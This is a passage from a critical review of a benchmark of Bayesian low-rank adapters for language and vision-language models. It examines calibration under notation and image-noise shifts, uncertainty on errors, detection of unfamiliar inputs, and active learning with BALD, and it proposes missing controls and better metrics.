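Skill mostly transferred from circuits to formulas but hardly at all in the other direction. Several methods scored exactly 61.3% on circuits with every seed, presumably because the model always gave the more common answer. A model that always gives that answer with 61.3% confidence gets an NLL of 0.67. Most of the results in the lower half of the table are close to 0.67 or worse, so those models learned nothing they could use on circuits.

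Temperature scaling does poorly here because the plain adapter had an ECE of only 2% to 3% on the notation it trained on. With almost no overconfidence to correct, the fitted temperature was close to 1 and did not help when the notation changed. In the model with 4 billion weights, trained on formulas and tested on circuits, it raised the NLL from 0.77 to 0.85. A temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, would explain this. On OpenBookQA the plain adapter was already overconfident on familiar questions, and correcting that also helped on unfamiliar ones. Temperature scaling therefore seems to help under shift only when the overconfidence is already visible in the held-out data, rather than created by the shift.

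BLoB had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled adapter in five of the eight comparisons, including all four with the two larger models, mostly because it was more accurate. Its calibration under shift was still poor, with an ECE between 11% and 21% in those four comparisons, compared with about 3% on the familiar notation. The gains were also unstable, with BLoB 14 points more accurate than the plain adapter at 4 billion weights but 12 points less accurate at 1.7 billion. Differences that large between neighbouring sizes suggest that training settles on one of several strategies, only some of which transfer, and that four seeds are too few to tell which method favours the ones that do.

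### Uncertainty on errors

For their other distribution shift, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the clean radiology images of SLAKE and tested it on 358 yes-or-no questions, with Gaussian noise added to the image pixels. They doubled the noise's standard deviation in steps from 1 to 128, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For each of four training seeds, they repeated the evaluation with ten draws of the noise.

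Accuracy and NLL got much worse for every method as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, Samplawski and colleagues measured each model's average predictive entropy on the questions it got wrong. Plain adapters, with or without weight decay, still had low entropy, so they were confident in their wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy, as did the temperature-scaled adapter, which was competitive with the Bayesian methods. The pattern was similar with adapters of rank 4 to 32, and the variational methods also beat the simple baselines on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

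High entropy on errors does not by itself show that a model can recognise them, because lowering confidence on every answer also raises that entropy. Suppose one model states 60% confidence in every answer, and another states 95% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. The first has the higher entropy on its errors, 0.67 against 0.61, but only the second model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

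On SLAKE, temperature scaling makes the adapter look better on this measure without making it any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With two options, dividing the logits by a constant never changes which of two questions has the higher confidence, so the plain and temperature-scaled adapters rank the questions identically. A test of the second claim would compare the uncertainty on wrong and right answers, for instance by measuring how often a randomly chosen error has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct answer. Wang and colleagues' plot of sampled vectors (section 5) hints that BLoB's samples scatter more on errors, but it covers only a few familiar questions.

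*Bayesian-LoRA* argues that better calibration helps in selective prediction, where a system answers only when it is confident and passes the other questions to a person or a larger model. Calibration does help someone choose a sensible threshold, such as answering only above 80% confidence. If the system must answer a fixed share of the questions, however, only the ranking of questions by confidence matters. On two-option questions, temperature scaling leaves that ranking unchanged, but sampling can change it, which could justify the extra passes. Accuracy at a fixed share of answered questions would test this better than ECE.

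### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence for the third claim. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods express greater uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs than single-valued adapters do, but detecting unfamiliar questions requires giving them higher scores than familiar ones, and a general rise in uncertainty doesn't establish that. A natural test would mix OpenBookQA and MMLU questions, score each by the mutual information between the answer and the weights, and measure how often a randomly chosen MMLU question scores higher than a randomly chosen OpenBookQA question.

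Good calibration under shift would not guarantee that a model can detect unfamiliar questions, because these can be easy and familiar ones can be hard. For example, Qwen3-8B with a BLoB adapter trained on elementary science answered 89% of the biology questions correctly. Predictive entropy rises with difficulty whether or not a question is familiar, so a detector based on it would partly measure difficulty. Mutual information avoids some of this problem, but the doubts in section 5 about what it measures in BLoB apply here too.

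A fair comparison would also need a single-pass baseline, such as the distance between a question's final-layer vector and those of the training questions. The frozen model already computes that vector. If this distance separated the two groups as well as ten sampled passes did, a distribution over the adapter's weights would add little for this purpose.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label next. The aim is to reach a given quality with fewer labels. Samplawski and colleagues applied it to SymbolicRegressionQA, the task of matching a plotted curve to its formula. They treated the 10,000 training questions as unlabelled and used Qwen3-VL-8B:

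1. Choose ten questions at random and reveal their answers.
2. Train a new adapter on the labelled questions for 1,000 steps.
3. Draw 1,000 of the remaining questions at random and score each one with the trained adapter.
4. Reveal the answers to the ten questions with the highest scores, add them to the labelled set, and return to step 2.

The score used to choose questions for labelling was predictive entropy for single-valued adapters. Bayesian adapters used mutual information, a criterion known as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Entropy scoring keeps selecting inherently ambiguous questions because the model stays unsure about them however many labels it gets, while BALD can skip them.

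Samplawski and colleagues consider choosing what to label the clearest case for Bayesian adapters in their benchmark. As the labelled set grew, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower test NLL than the single-valued adapters. ScalaBL did especially well, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its small random vector being a useful constraint when labels are few. Deep ensembles and TFB also did well. BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, which it easily beats on the standard tasks. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because a few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

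However, the Bayesian methods in this experiment both choose different questions and produce better-calibrated probabilities from whatever questions they have. With the usual batch size of four, 1,000 steps amount to 400 passes over the first ten questions or 40 passes over a set of 100. Plain adapters become extremely overconfident under that much repetition, as they did on Winogrande-small, so a Bayesian method would probably have a lower NLL even if it picked its questions at random.

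The task also makes it hard for BALD to outperform entropy. A program derives each answer from the formula that produced the curve, so the answers contain no labelling mistakes, and ambiguity arises only when two formulas look alike on the plot. A task in which annotators often disagree would better test the difference between BALD and entropy.

In principle, temperature scaling is least suited to active learning, because it needs held-out labels and active learning is meant to avoid collecting labels. Fitting a temperature on the benchmark's 1,000 validation questions would use more labels than 90 rounds of selection.

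Samplawski and colleagues do not describe a control that selects questions at random. Training each method twice, once on the questions it scored highest and once on random ones, would separate how much its uncertainty estimates help in choosing labels from how much it benefits from resisting overfitting. Comparing accuracy as well as NLL would also help, because better-chosen questions should raise accuracy, while a change in calibration alone should not.
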